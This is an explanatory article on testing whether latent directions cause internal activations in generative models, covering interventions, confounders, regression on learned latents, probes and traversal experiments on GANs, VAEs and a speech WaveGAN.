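# Testing whether latent directions cause internal activations in generative models

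## What does it mean to say that a latent direction causes an internal activation?

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images, sounds or text resembling its training data. Many such models start from a vector of random numbers, the latent code, and turn it into an output through many layers of units. A unit's activation is the value it takes while the model computes a particular output. Moving the latent code along certain straight lines, called latent directions, changes the output in ways that people can name, such as turning a face to the left, adding a smile or brightening a room. Often the activation of some unit deep inside the network changes along with the smile, and it is natural to say that the direction causes the activation and that the activation produces the smile.

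The statement that a latent direction causes an internal activation combines several causal claims, and an experiment that supports one of them may not settle the others. To separate them, we need to define fairly exactly what a latent code is, what it means to change a variable from outside, and what counts as an effect.

### Where the latent code enters

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns latent codes into images, and a second network learns to tell those images from real ones. Only the generator is needed after training. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses a data point into a range of likely latent codes, and a decoder, which turns codes back into data. The decoder is the VAE's generator. In both families, the codes usually come from a simple distribution with independent components.

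Diffusion models start from pure noise and remove it in many small steps, running the same network at each step. The starting noise serves as the latent code, and every unit has a new activation at every step. In flow matching, a closely related method, the network outputs a velocity at each moment, and the sample follows it from noise to image. *Causality–Δ* (Rezvan, Gille and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole path from noise to image as a single function of the starting noise and studies how a small change in the noise alters the finished image.

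Language models start from a prompt rather than a latent code of this kind, and each layer updates a vector, the hidden state, for each piece of text. For these models, "latent direction" usually means a direction in the space of hidden states at a chosen layer. The experimenter adds a multiple of that direction to the hidden state and observes the effects on later layers and on the generated text. The change doesn't affect earlier layers during that pass, because the computation only runs forward.

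Below, z is the latent code, v is a latent direction, α is the distance moved along v, h is an activation and y is the output.

### The generator as a causal graph

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a family of philosophical theories guided by the idea that if C is a genuine cause of E, then manipulating C in the right way is a means of changing E. This idea is hard to apply in medicine or economics, because nobody has a full list of what influences what and researchers can cleanly manipulate only a few variables.

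In a trained generator, every activation is a fixed function of values computed before it, so one can draw a graph with a node for each variable and an arrow to it from each of its inputs. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, draw such a graph for GANs and VAEs, with independent latent variables at the top, followed by the channels of a hidden layer (a channel is a set of units that apply the same filter across the image) and then the output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, do the same for a language model of 7 billion parameters, with the prompt in place of the latent code. For networks that draw extra random numbers while they run, as many diffusion models do, they add a node for each source of noise. They point out that, unlike in most causal research, the experimenter knows the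 causal model with certainty, down to single parameters, and can read and set any variable in it.

Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, written do(h = h′). For an activation in the middle of the network, the intervention replaces the function that normally computes h with the constant h′. This removes the arrows into h, and the network recomputes everything downstream from the new value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, call this a hard intervention and distinguish it from a soft one, which replaces the function with another function. Adding αv to a hidden state is a soft intervention because the new value still depends on the old one. The latent code z has no arrows into it, so setting it overrides only the random draw.

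The graph also shows why observing the network as it runs gives weaker evidence. Two channels in one layer may rise and fall together over thousands of generated images, although neither feeds the other, because both depend on the same latent variable. Such a common cause is called a confounder. Besserve and colleagues note that internal activations are generally not independent of each other, even though the latents that produce them are independent by design.

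Geiger and colleagues concede that, in an obvious sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since its weights and activation functions account for everything it does. But researchers still lack a short description that people can understand and that stays true to those facts. "This direction causes that activation" is a candidate for such a description, and researchers have to test whether it fairly summarizes the many thousands of multiplications behind it.

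The graph also describes only the generator. If a direction both lengthens the hair and softens the jaw in generated portraits, that is a fact about how the generator computes faces, not evidence that hair affects jaws. McGrath and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that networks form causal models of their training data. Rezvan and colleagues assume that their data come from an unknown causal process and that a flow model can implicitly learn it, but intervening on the generator does not test this additional assumption.

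### The total effect

With these pieces in place, the effect of a direction on an activation has a definite meaning. It is the difference between two expected values:

total effect of v on h = E[h | do(z + αv)] − E[h | do(z)]

The first term is the average activation when the experimenter moves the code a distance α along v, and the second is the average when the code stays at z. Both averages are over whatever remains random once the code is fixed, such as the noise a diffusion model adds during sampling. In a generator without such noise, the expression reduces to h(z + αv) − h(z), which takes two runs to compute. The experimenter can then average the result over many codes z to describe the generator as a whole. The total effect on the output has the same form, with y in place of h.

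Pearl (2013) writes in *Direct and Indirect Effects* that the total effect is the easiest causal quantity to interpret, define and estimate, and the one that randomised experiments normally measure. He also notes that experiments on people can rarely test the same patients both with and without the treatment, so they compare groups. With a generator, however, the experimenter can run the same latent code with and without the shift to measure the effect on that individual code.

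The total effect combines all paths from the direction to the activation, and these paths can work against each other. Pearl's example is a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which makes thrombosis more likely, so the total effect combines a harmful path with a protective one. McGrath and colleagues give a minimal network version, y = x + f, in which a later part of the network computes f = −x. Changing x leaves y at zero even though x feeds directly into y, so a total effect of zero does not rule out a connection.

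### Four claims

Papers that link a latent direction to an internal activation tend to assert one or more of the following.

1. The direction changes the activation: moving z along v alters h.
2. The activation changes the output: setting h to another value alters y.
3. The activation carries the direction's effect to the output: v alters y, and does so at least partly by way of h.
4. The direction, or the activation, stands for a named concept such as age, smiling or honesty.

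The first claim concerns the part of the network between the latent code and the activation, and an experimenter can test it by measuring the total effect defined above. To test the second, the experimenter must intervene on the activation directly, because moving the latent code changes many activations at once. The third claim is about mediation, so testing it requires changing the code while controlling the activation, for instance by moving z while holding h at the value it had before the change.

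Unlike the first three claims, the fourth adds an interpretation to the causal facts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss it in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* for steering, which adds a direction v, scaled by α, to a language model's hidden state h while the model writes. They write this as do(h := h + αv). If the model refuses requests more often as α rises, then v gives control over refusal. This doesn't show that the model has a refusal variable and that v is that variable, because v may mix several concepts, other directions may work equally well, and the shift may act through a shortcut that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

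Names for single units are no more reliable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the computations inside neural networks, describes how researchers hoped to find one meaning for each neuron but found that many neurons respond to several unrelated features. The review also distinguishes between starting with a component and asking what role it has, and starting with a human concept and searching for a component that matches it. Researchers looking for a named latent direction usually do the second, so they choose the name before they search.

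Some evidence suggests that authors conflate such claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten prominent papers on the inner workings of networks and found none with a section stating the assumptions its causal conclusion required. Five of the ten used a success score, such as the size of an ablation effect, as causal support without explaining why that score singled out the proposed mechanism. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts can't be used to estimate a rate for the field. They extended the audit to thirty papers with two coders, who worked from titles and abstracts, not the full text. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the method established. Their measure depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes", which some authors use without causal intent. Both surveys suggest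 that authors word claims more strongly than their evidence supports, but neither establishes how often this happens.

### A toy generator

A generator small enough to solve by hand shows how the claims come apart. Let the latent code consist of two independent numbers, z1 and z2, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the hidden layer have two units,

a = z1 and b = z1 + z2,

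and let the output be y = 2b. One may think of y as the brightness of an image.

Raising the direction z1 by 1 while holding z2 fixed raises units a and b by 1 each and the output y, the image's brightness, by 2. Across many random codes, a and y have a covariance of 2 and standard deviations of 1 and √8, so their correlation is 2/√8, or about 0.71. These results show that z1 changes both a and brightness, and that a tracks brightness fairly well, but they do not show that z1 brightens the image through a.

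Setting a directly to any value changes neither b nor y, because no arrow leads from a to the output. The correlation between a and y came entirely from the confounder z1, which feeds both a and b.

| Claim, for the direction z1 | Unit a | Unit b |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The direction changes the activation | Yes, by 1 | Yes, by 1 |
| 2. The activation changes the output | No | Yes, by 2 for each step of 1 |
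| 3. The activation carries the effect to the output | No | Yes, all of it |

The first row is the same for both units, so recording activations while moving the latent code cannot by itself reveal a mechanism. As for the fourth claim, "brightness unit" would be the wrong name for unit a. It fits unit b better, but the toy example cannot confirm it, because the example has only one output property and a real unit might also alter colour or contrast. It would also be wrong to call z1 the brightness direction, because raising z2 brightens the image just as much.

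It might seem that the first two claims, once both are established, add up to the third. A small change to the toy shows that they do not. Let the output be y = 2b + max(0, a − 10), so that a contributes to the output only above 10. Setting a to 12 now raises y by 2, and the second claim holds. But when z1 moves from 0 to 1, a moves from 0 to 1 as well, far below the threshold, and the whole change in the output still passes through b. The direction changes a, a can change the output, and a carries none of the direction's effect. (A standard normal latent practically never exceeds 10, so the experiment that established the second claim also put the unit in a state it would not reach by itself.)

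### Why the existence of an effect says little

The philosophers' definition of a cause is easy to meet. *Measuring Causal Invariance Formally* states a minimal criterion, under which C causes E if at least one ideal intervention on C changes E. An ideal intervention disturbs no other variable at the moment of the change. Geiger and colleagues set a similarly low bar for drawing an arrow from one variable to another in a network. They require only that two settings of the first variable produce different values of the second while everything else is held fixed in some way.

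In a densely connected network, almost every pair of direction and unit passes this test. Suppose that a unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of all the latent numbers, w·z plus a constant. Moving the code by αv changes that sum by α(w·v), which is zero only if v is exactly perpendicular to the weight vector w, and this almost never happens with trained weights. If the latent code has 512 independent standard normal components, the weighted sum varies across codes with a standard deviation equal to the length of w. A step of length 1 in a random, meaningless direction typically shifts the sum by that length divided by √512, or about 4% of a standard deviation. This shift is small but easy to measure by computer, and with enough runs it will be statistically significant even against background noise. Later layers mix the units again and spread the influence further. The exceptions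 are units that are zero both before and after the move, as units with a cut-off often are.

So the first claim, without further detail, is true of nearly every direction and unit, and we learn almost nothing by confirming it. The informative questions are how large the effect is, how selective it is, and whether it persists across latent codes.

Activations have no natural scale, so we need to choose one to measure the size of an effect. A sensible choice is the standard deviation of the unit's activation over ordinary latent codes. In the toy generator, raising z1 by 1 increases a and b by the same raw amount, but this is a full standard deviation for a and 0.71 of one for b.

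Selectivity has a counterpart in the philosophy of biology, causal specificity, which Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, connects with how closely a causal relation approaches the ideal of one cause and one effect. *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for* describes his view that specificity comes in degrees and is greatest when each value of the cause pairs with exactly one value of the effect. Unit a depends only on z1, so z1 can be recovered exactly from a's value, but z1 also changes b, so it is not fully selective for a. In a large generator, a direction that shifts one channel by a standard deviation may shift hundreds of others by as much, which leaves little reason to single out that one.

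Woodward's term for persistence is stability, the extent to which a relation continues to hold when background conditions change. Here the background is the rest of the latent code or, in a language model, the prompt. If we add a third unit, c = z1 × z2, to the toy model, raising z1 by 1 changes c by exactly z2, which is 1.5 for one code and −1.5 for another. The total effect on c averages zero over all codes, although the effect is nonzero for almost every code and often large. Besserve and colleagues averaged absolute values when they measured how groups of channels influence the image, because the sign of the influence may differ from sample to sample. For c, that average is about 0.80. Averaging absolute values discards the sign, however, so a direction that reliably raises a unit can receive the same score as one that raises it for half the codes and lowers it for the rest. A report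 of an average effect therefore also needs the spread across codes and the share of codes on which the activation moved in the expected direction.

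## When does a correlation between a latent variable and an activation already show causation?

A correlation between a latent variable and an activation shows causation when the latent variable's value was chosen purely at random. A plain GAN meets this condition because a random number generator draws each coordinate of the latent code independently of the others. *StyleGenes* (2023) notes that early GANs drew these values from a uniform distribution and later ones from a standard normal distribution.

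Suppose a researcher generates 10,000 images, records the coordinate z_j and the activation h for each, and averages h over the images in which z_j is close to c. This estimates E[h | z_j = c], which describes codes that happened to have that value. An intervention would instead set z_j to c in every run and leave the remaining coordinates, z_rest, to chance:

E[h | z_j = c] = average of h(c, z_rest) over the values of z_rest that occur together with z_j = c

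E[h | do(z_j = c)] = average of h(c, z_rest) over all values of z_rest

If the coordinates of the code are independent, z_rest has the same distribution whatever the value of z_j, so the two averages are equal. Sampling from the generator is therefore a randomised experiment in which the random number generator assigns a value of z_j to each image, much as a coin toss assigns patients to a drug or a placebo. The averages are still equal if the network draws further noise while it runs, as long as that noise is independent of the code.

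The equality holds only within the sampled range. A standard normal coordinate exceeds 3 in roughly one draw out of 740, so 10,000 images include about 13 such cases, and extending a curve from them to z_j = 6 is extrapolation. The equality also concerns averages. The responses of the toy unit c = z1 × z2 to z1 cancel out across codes, so sampling shows no correlation between the two. Even with independent latents, where a correlation is good evidence of an effect, a missing correlation is poor evidence that there is none.

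Sampling is also an inefficient way to find small effects. If a unit adds up 512 coordinates with equal weights, its correlation with each one is 1/√512, or about 0.044. The random error of a correlation over n images is about 1/√n, so it takes about 2,000 images for the true correlation to be twice the error. Comparing two runs of the same latent code, with one coordinate changed in the second, removes this error because the other 511 coordinates stay fixed.

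For directions that combine several coordinates, the equality depends on the code's distribution. A standard normal code has the same distribution after any rotation, so its component along any direction v is independent of everything perpendicular to v, and the equality still holds. A uniform code lacks this symmetry, so the equality can fail. If z1 and z2 are uniform between −1 and 1, their sum can reach 2 only when both equal 1, so z1 − z2 must then be 0. A unit that computes |z1 − z2| therefore has a lower average activation when z1 + z2 is near 2 or −2, even though moving a code along the direction (1, 1) doesn't change the unit's activation.

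### Learned latent codes

Many researchers look for directions in a latent code that the network has computed, rather than in the randomly drawn code. The best-known example is StyleGAN, a GAN that produces photorealistic faces. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) placed eight fully connected layers, called the mapping network, between the random code z and the layers that generate the image. The mapping network turns z into an intermediate code w of 512 numbers, which sets the scale and offset of the channels in every later layer. They wanted w to be free of any fixed distribution so that training could straighten the directions that correspond to properties of the image.

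In StyleGAN, a correlation between z and an activation still shows causation, because z is sampled at random. But the coordinates of w are not guaranteed to be independent. They are all functions of the same z, which makes z a confounder for any two of them.

Suppose two latent coordinates, w1 and w2, each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.6, and a unit's activation h equals w2. Among codes with w1 = c, the average of w2 is 0.6c, so a regression of h on w1 has a slope of 0.6. If the experimenter sets w1 to c and leaves w2 alone, h does not change and the slope is 0, so the observed slope comes entirely from the confounder w2.

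The same calculation works for any direction v when w is normally distributed with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The average code among those whose component along v equals c is

E[w | vᵀw = c] = μ + Σv(c − vᵀμ)/(vᵀΣv).

If an experimenter instead moves every code along v until that component equals c, the average code becomes μ + v(c − vᵀμ)/(vᵀv). This intervention shifts the average along v, whereas selecting codes shifts it along Σv. In the example, v is (1, 0) and Σv is (1, 0.6), so images selected for a high w1 also tend to have a high w2. The two shifts agree only if Σv is a multiple of v.

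For StyleGAN, the formula is an approximation and requires a change of coordinates. Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, plotted the distribution of w and found it highly irregular. The last step of the mapping network multiplies negative values by 0.2. When they undid this step by multiplying negative values by 5, the distribution became close to normal, and they could estimate its μ and Σ. *Improved StyleGAN Embedding* (2020) made the same correction and reported a distribution with a single peak and correlated coordinates that was still not exactly normal. A straight line in the corrected coordinates bends in the original ones wherever a coordinate changes sign, so researchers have to state which space their direction is straight in.

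Regressing the activation on all latents at once often fixes the problem. In the example, regressing h on both coordinates gives w1 a coefficient of 0 and w2 a coefficient of 1, the same values that interventions would give. The regression has to include every latent that affects the activation and is correlated with the one of interest. This is feasible with StyleGAN because the researcher can record all 512 latents. The latents also have to vary somewhat independently of each other. At a correlation of 0.6, 64% of the variance of w1 remains once w2 is known, but at 0.99 only 2% remains, and the standard error of the estimate is about seven times as large as with uncorrelated latents.

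If the latents are normally distributed, the coefficients of a linear regression on all of them equal the average slopes of h, even if h is nonlinear, by Stein's lemma. With other distributions, a linear regression can show an effect that does not exist. Let w2 be standard normal, let w1 = w2² plus independent noise of variance 2, and let h = w2². Although h does not depend on w1, a linear regression on both latents gives w1 a coefficient of 0.5, because w1 substitutes for the missing squared term. Wulff and Torralba's corrected coordinates are therefore safer than the raw w for a linear regression.

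Regression cannot separate the effects of two inputs that never differ. StyleGAN ordinarily sends the same w to every layer, so observation cannot reveal which layer's copy affects a later activation. To separate the copies, an experimenter has to give some layers a different code, as Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues did in *GANSpace* (2020). Moving w along one direction at all layers turned the head and changed apparent gender, but moving it at only the first three layers mostly just turned the head.

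### From activations back to latents: GANSpace

Härkönen and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to look for useful latent directions without labelled images. PCA finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The points' coordinates along these directions are uncorrelated.

In a PCA of a million samples of StyleGAN's w, the first 100 of the 512 components held 85% of the variance. If w varied equally in all directions, 100 components would hold about 20%. Each component is a direction v for which Σv is a multiple of v, where Σ is the covariance of w. So if w is normally distributed, selecting codes by their position along a component shifts the average code in the same way as moving codes along that component.

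Because w is not exactly normal, uncorrelated components may still depend on each other. Härkönen and colleagues measured the mutual information between pairs of components, which captures any form of dependence. They found between 0 and 0.3 bits, compared with 6.9 to 8.7 bits of entropy in each component, and concluded that the components were very nearly independent. This comparison makes the dependence look somewhat weaker than it is, since two normal variables with 0.3 bits of mutual information have a correlation of about 0.58. But they estimated these values by sorting a million samples into a grid of a million cells, which overstates dependence. Their conclusion is plausible for most pairs, but a correlation along a component is still less trustworthy than one with a coordinate of z.

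BigGAN, a generator trained on many classes of objects, has no learned code w, and its z is isotropic, so PCA on z would find nothing. Härkönen and colleagues took a longer route:

1. They drew random codes z and recorded the activations at the first linear layer.
2. They applied PCA to these activations, which gave components v_k in the space of activations.
3. They drew new random codes, measured the coordinate x_k of each along component v_k, and found by least squares the latent direction u_k for which u_k·x_k best predicts z.
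4. They edited images by adding multiples of u_k to z.

Only the last step is an intervention. PCA describes which activations vary together, and the regression in the third step is correlational and predicts the cause, z, from its effect, x_k. Its solution is the covariance of z with x_k divided by the variance of x_k.

This backward regression nevertheless finds a direction that moves the activations as intended. For a layer y = Az + b with independent latents of variance 1, the regression gives u_k = Aᵀv_k/λ_k, where v_k is the k-th principal component of the activations and λ_k is its variance. Since AAᵀv_k = λ_k v_k, adding u_k to z changes the activations by exactly v_k and leaves the other components unchanged. Because the latents are independent, u_k also excludes latent coordinates that do not affect the layer. If the latents were correlated, u_k could include some of these coordinates.

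At later layers, the activations are no longer a linear function of z. If z is normally distributed, the regression returns the average slope of x_k, so a small step along u_k still raises x_k on average, but it may lower x_k for some values of z and change other components. Härkönen and colleagues got more useful controls from the first linear layer than from later ones, although they did not test whether nonlinearity was the reason.

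The edits show that moving z along u_k changes the image, for instance by zooming out, but not that the activation component v_k produces the zoom. BigGAN also feeds z directly into its later layers, so an edit to z can change the image without acting through v_k, even though v_k was used to find u_k.

### Probes and hidden states

Randomising the latent code does not randomise the activations independently of one another. As in the toy generator, a shared latent can still confound two activations, or an activation and the output. So even in a plain GAN, a correlation between an activation and the output does not by itself show causation, unlike one between a latent and an activation.

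Correlations with a language model's hidden states are harder to interpret because researchers usually choose the prompts. To find a direction for honesty, they may compare the average hidden states for prompts that ask for true statements with those for prompts that ask for false ones. The two sets of prompts may also differ in length, vocabulary or tone, and any of these differences can contribute to the direction. If researchers instead assigned an instruction to statements at random, they could attribute the average change in the hidden states to the instruction, but they still would not know what the direction does in later layers.

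Researchers often use a probe, a small model trained to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations of a larger model. The weights of a linear probe define a direction, and high accuracy means that the activations contain information about the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test with interventions.

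Experiments also show a gap between containing information and using it. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes amnesic probing, in which Elazar and colleagues removed a property from a model's representation and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They found that a probe's accuracy was not correlated with the property's importance to the task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that features or directions chosen by a probe had weak effects in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) tested two multimodal models and found that such features or directions had a selective effect in Chameleon-7B but not in BAGEL.

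Matsumoto, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing and Manipulating Intermediate Values in Neural Math Problem Solvers*, carried out both steps, correlation and manipulation, on one small network. They trained a six-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 190,000 synthetic equations with up to five additions or subtractions of integers from 1 to 1,000. On 10,000 test equations it was almost perfect, with an R² of 0.9988. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the mean, and negative for worse ones.)

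They then applied PCA to the activations of each layer for equations of the form a − (b − c), and compared the ten largest components with the values in the equation. One component in layer 3 had a correlation of 0.973 with b, and one in layer 4 had a correlation of 0.81. If the integers in the synthetic equations were drawn independently at random, these correlations show that b affects the activations, for the same reason as in a plain GAN. They don't show whether the activations affect the answer.

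To test this, Matsumoto and colleagues took the equation 617 − (555 − 602), which the network correctly solved as 664. They scaled the activations along the layer-3 component, and the answer moved between about 200 and 1,000. For each answer, they calculated the value of b (originally 555) that would have produced it. An answer of 700, for example, corresponds to b = 519. This gave them a predicted setting of the component for every b, which they compared with the actual setting when they entered different values of b into the equation.

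For layer 3, predicted and actual settings had a correlation of 0.986 and an R² of 0.687. The component thus moved the answer in the way a change in b would, though not by exactly the right amount, since correlation ignores errors of scale and offset and R² does not. For layer 4, the correlation was still 0.802, but R² was about −10,600, which means the typical error was about a hundred times the standard deviation of the actual settings. To imitate a change in b, the experimenters had to change the layer-4 component far more than b itself ever does, which suggests that the answer hardly depends on that component. Perhaps the network has already combined b with the other numbers by layer 4 and no longer uses what remains of b.

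Many readers would have taken a correlation of 0.81 as enough to conclude that layer 4 represents b for later use, and only the manipulation showed otherwise. This evidence is narrow because Matsumoto and colleagues report the manipulation for a single equation, and some of the settings they imposed do not occur in their data. The component with the higher correlation was also the one that passed the test, so the size of a correlation may still be informative.

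### Codes obtained by encoding data

A VAE's latents are independent when they are sampled from its prior, the fixed distribution that its designers chose. But researchers often study a VAE using latents that its encoder computes from a dataset. The images determine these latents, so features that are correlated in the images may also be correlated in the latents.

GANs have no encoder, so researchers search for a code that reproduces a given photograph, but the search can return the wrong code. Wulff and Torralba tested this search on generated faces whose true codes they knew, allowing a separate w for each group of layers. The average distance between the recovered and true codes was 228. When they added a penalty for codes that were unlikely under their normal distribution, the average distance fell to 31, but the error in the reproduced images hardly changed, from 0.06 to 0.05. A good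 reproduction is therefore weak evidence that the search found the right code, and any correlation computed from recovered codes includes the search's errors.

Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, developed a way to compare correlations in encoded data with interventions on the latents. They draw a code z from the prior, decode it into an image and encode that image again. Call the resulting code r(z). The VAE's training teaches the decoder to ignore small random shifts in the code, so r(z) should keep the information that changes the image and lose the rest. Next they replace one coordinate, z_j, with a new random value, repeat the procedure, and measure how far each coordinate of the re-encoded code has moved:

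M_jk² = ½ · E[(r_k(z with new z_j) − r_k(z))²]

These values form the latent response matrix. A diagonal entry M_jj is near 1 if the encoder can recover the new value of z_j from the image, since two independent standard normal values have an average squared difference of 2. It is near 0 if the decoder ignores z_j. An off-diagonal entry M_jk measures how much changing latent j moves the re-encoded latent k. Leeb and colleagues read the matrix as a causal graph of the latents. They allow cycles in the graph because a model may spread a circular property such as hue over two latents.

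If the dataset has labels for the factors that generated its images, such as the size or shape of an object, a second matrix links latents to factors. For factor c, they take images that differ only in c and draw the new values of z_j from the codes of those images. The entry M*_cj then measures how strongly latent j responds to changes that only c could have produced. The causal disentanglement score (CDS) condenses this matrix into one number:

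CDS = (sum over latents j of the largest M*_cj) / (sum of all M*_cj)

The score is a ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, suppose one latent has responses of 0.9 to size and 0.1 to shape, and another has responses of 0 and 0.8. Each latent's largest response adds up to 1.7, and all the responses add up to 1.8, so the ratio is 0.94. The lowest possible ratio with two factors is 0.5, so the rescaled score is 0.89.

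The established score for comparison is DCI-D. It is calculated from a matrix of how useful each latent is to a classifier that predicts the factors from encoded images, so it measures correlation and doesn't use the decoder. Leeb and colleagues computed both scores for β-VAEs trained on 3D-Shapes, a dataset of simple synthetic scenes. The number in a model's name is β, the weight of the training term that pushes codes towards the prior.

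| Model | CDS, 12 latents | DCI-D, 12 latents | CDS, 24 latents | DCI-D, 24 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-VAE | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 2-VAE | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 4-VAE | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 8-VAE | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

For the 4-VAE with 12 latents, CDS is 0.58 and DCI-D is 0.46, and CDS is higher for all eight models. Leeb and colleagues suggest that DCI-D is too low because it counts latents that correlate with a factor without affecting it. The scores are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because they are based on different measurements and nobody knows the correct value. Leeb and colleagues also expected such correlations to lower DCI-D especially for models with more latents, but the gap between the two scores is much smaller with 24 latents than with 12 for three of the four values of β, and the same for the fourth.

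A high CDS can also be misleading. On a second dataset, MPI3D, the 8-VAE trained on the simplest images scored a perfect 1 on CDS but 0.13 on DCI-D. CDS penalises a latent for responding to several factors, but it doesn't penalise a model when no latent responds to a factor. A model that ignores most of its latents can therefore score well, and Leeb and colleagues report that another of their MPI3D models used only two.

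Leeb and colleagues' most instructive case is a pair of latents in the 4-VAE with 24 latents. The DCI matrix linked dimension 4 to object size, labelled "scale". In the response matrix, however, changing dimension 20 moved the re-encoded dimension 4, but not vice versa. The interventions also identified dimension 20 as the one that mainly affects scale. They concluded that dimension 20 is a cause of dimension 4 in the model's learned graph, and that this is why dimension 4 correlates with scale.

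The interventions support the claim that dimension 20 changes the object's size more than dimension 4 does. The claim that dimension 20 causes dimension 4 needs a narrower reading. Both dimensions are inputs to the decoder with no arrow between them, and the prior draws them independently, so setting z_20 cannot change z_4. It does change r_4, the encoder's estimate of dimension 4 from the new image. This effect passes from z_20 through the decoder to the image, then through the encoder to r_4, so the causal claim describes the two networks together.

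Several mechanisms in this loop could produce the same entry in the matrix. Dimension 20 may change a detail in the decoder's output that the encoder represents in dimension 4, or the encoder may fail to separate two kinds of detail. Changing z_20 may also move the code out of the region that real images occupy, and decoding and re-encoding may then move it back along both dimensions. Leeb and colleagues illustrate this last possibility and take it as a sign that the two latents are related. To find out what dimension 20 does inside the decoder, an experimenter can leave out the encoder, change only z_20 and record the decoder's activations.

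## What does moving along a latent direction and recording each layer establish?

In a traversal, an experimenter changes one latent in steps, keeps everything else fixed and records the activations at each step. This measures the latent's total effect on every layer. Beguš and Zhou (2021), in *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms*, applied the procedure to a GAN that generates speech and concluded that single latents have a causal relationship with activations in the intermediate layers. Their recordings support this conclusion but do not show whether the recorded activations produce the sound.

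### Finding a latent for the sound [s]

Beguš and Zhou used the WaveGAN generator from Beguš's *Generative Adversarial Phonology* (2020). A WaveGAN is a GAN that produces audio waveforms. Beguš had trained this one on 5,463 short recordings of American English in which p, t or k comes before a vowel. In 533 of them, an [s] comes before the consonant, as in "spit" rather than "pit". The generator turns a latent code of 100 independent numbers between −1 and 1 into about one second of sound.

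To find the latents related to [s], Beguš generated 3,800 clips from random codes and marked by hand the 271 (7.1%) that contained an [s]. Six regression models then predicted the presence of [s] from the latents. Their estimates dropped sharply after the top seven latents, including z11. Because the latents are independent, these correlations were already good evidence of an effect. Beguš tested them by generating new clips with latents set to chosen values.

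| Latents set by the experimenter | Clips with an [s] |
|---|---|
| None | 7% of 3,800 |
| All seven, at 1 or −1 | 73 of 100 |
| z11 alone, at −15 | 87 of 100 |
| z11 alone, at −25 | 96 of 100 |

So z11 affects the presence of [s], although it has a near-decisive effect only at values that the generator never received in training.

Beguš also checked whether any latent would do the same if moved far enough. The test set each of 31 latents to 4.5 or −4.5 in 100 clips, with the same random values for the other 99 latents each time. For several latents that the regressions had ranked low, such as z90 and z4, the share of clips with an [s] stayed close to 7%. Moving two other low-ranked latents, z41 and z98, did produce many clips with an [s]. Beguš explains that their effect on [s] appears mostly outside the range from −1 to 1, where the regressions had no data.

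### Following z11 through the layers

This WaveGAN has four convolutional layers between the latent code and the sound. Each filter in a layer produces a feature map, which is a series of activations over time. The first layer has 512 maps with 64 time points each, and the fourth has 64 maps with 4,096 time points each. After each of these layers, a function called ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

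Beguš and Zhou moved z11 between 5 and −15 in steps of 2, over 11 runs, and kept the other 99 latents at the same random values. For each run and layer, they averaged all the feature maps after ReLU to summarise the layer as a single curve over time.

In the first layer, the curve rose into spikes at four time points as z11 fell, and did not grow as much elsewhere. In the second layer, a more detailed pattern appeared where the finished clip has the hiss of the [s]. In the third layer, the hiss became distinct from the vowel and grew relative to it. The fourth layer showed the hiss, the silence before the stop consonant and the vibration of the vowel, all closely matching the timing of the finished sound. The output gradually changed from a clip without [s] to one with [s].

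They repeated the procedure on a model of reduplication from Beguš's *Identity-Based Patterns in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020). Reduplication copies a syllable, as when "pali" becomes "papali". Besides 98 ordinary latents, the model has two code variables, c1 and c2, which are always (1, 0) or (0, 1) in training. Training rewards the generator when another network recovers the code from the sound. The generator learned to use the code for reduplication. A copied syllable appeared in 22 of 100 clips with the code at (1, 0) and in 60 with it at (0, 1). The counts were 2 at (5, 0) and 87 at (0, 5).

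Beguš and Zhou raised c2 from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25. In the first layer, activation rose at a few time points where the original and copied vowels occur, though less distinctly than the spikes for [s]. Later layers showed two vowels with a consonant between them.

### What the recordings support

For the code that Beguš and Zhou plotted, moving z11 changed the averaged activations of all four layers. A confounder can't explain this, because the other 99 latents had the same values in all 11 runs. This establishes the first of the four claims for that code, that the direction changes the activation.

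The recordings do not establish the second or third claim, that the four spikes produce the hiss or carry z11's effect to it. In this generator, the latent code enters only at the start and each layer receives input only from the layer before it, so some activations in the first layer must carry z11's effect on the sound. But that layer has 512 × 64 = 32,768 activations, and z11 may change thousands of them. The spikes are only the changes that stand out in the average. They could have no influence on the hiss, like unit a in the toy generator, which followed z1 closely but had no influence on brightness. To find out, an experimenter would have to return the activations at those four time points to their earlier values and check whether the [s] disappears.

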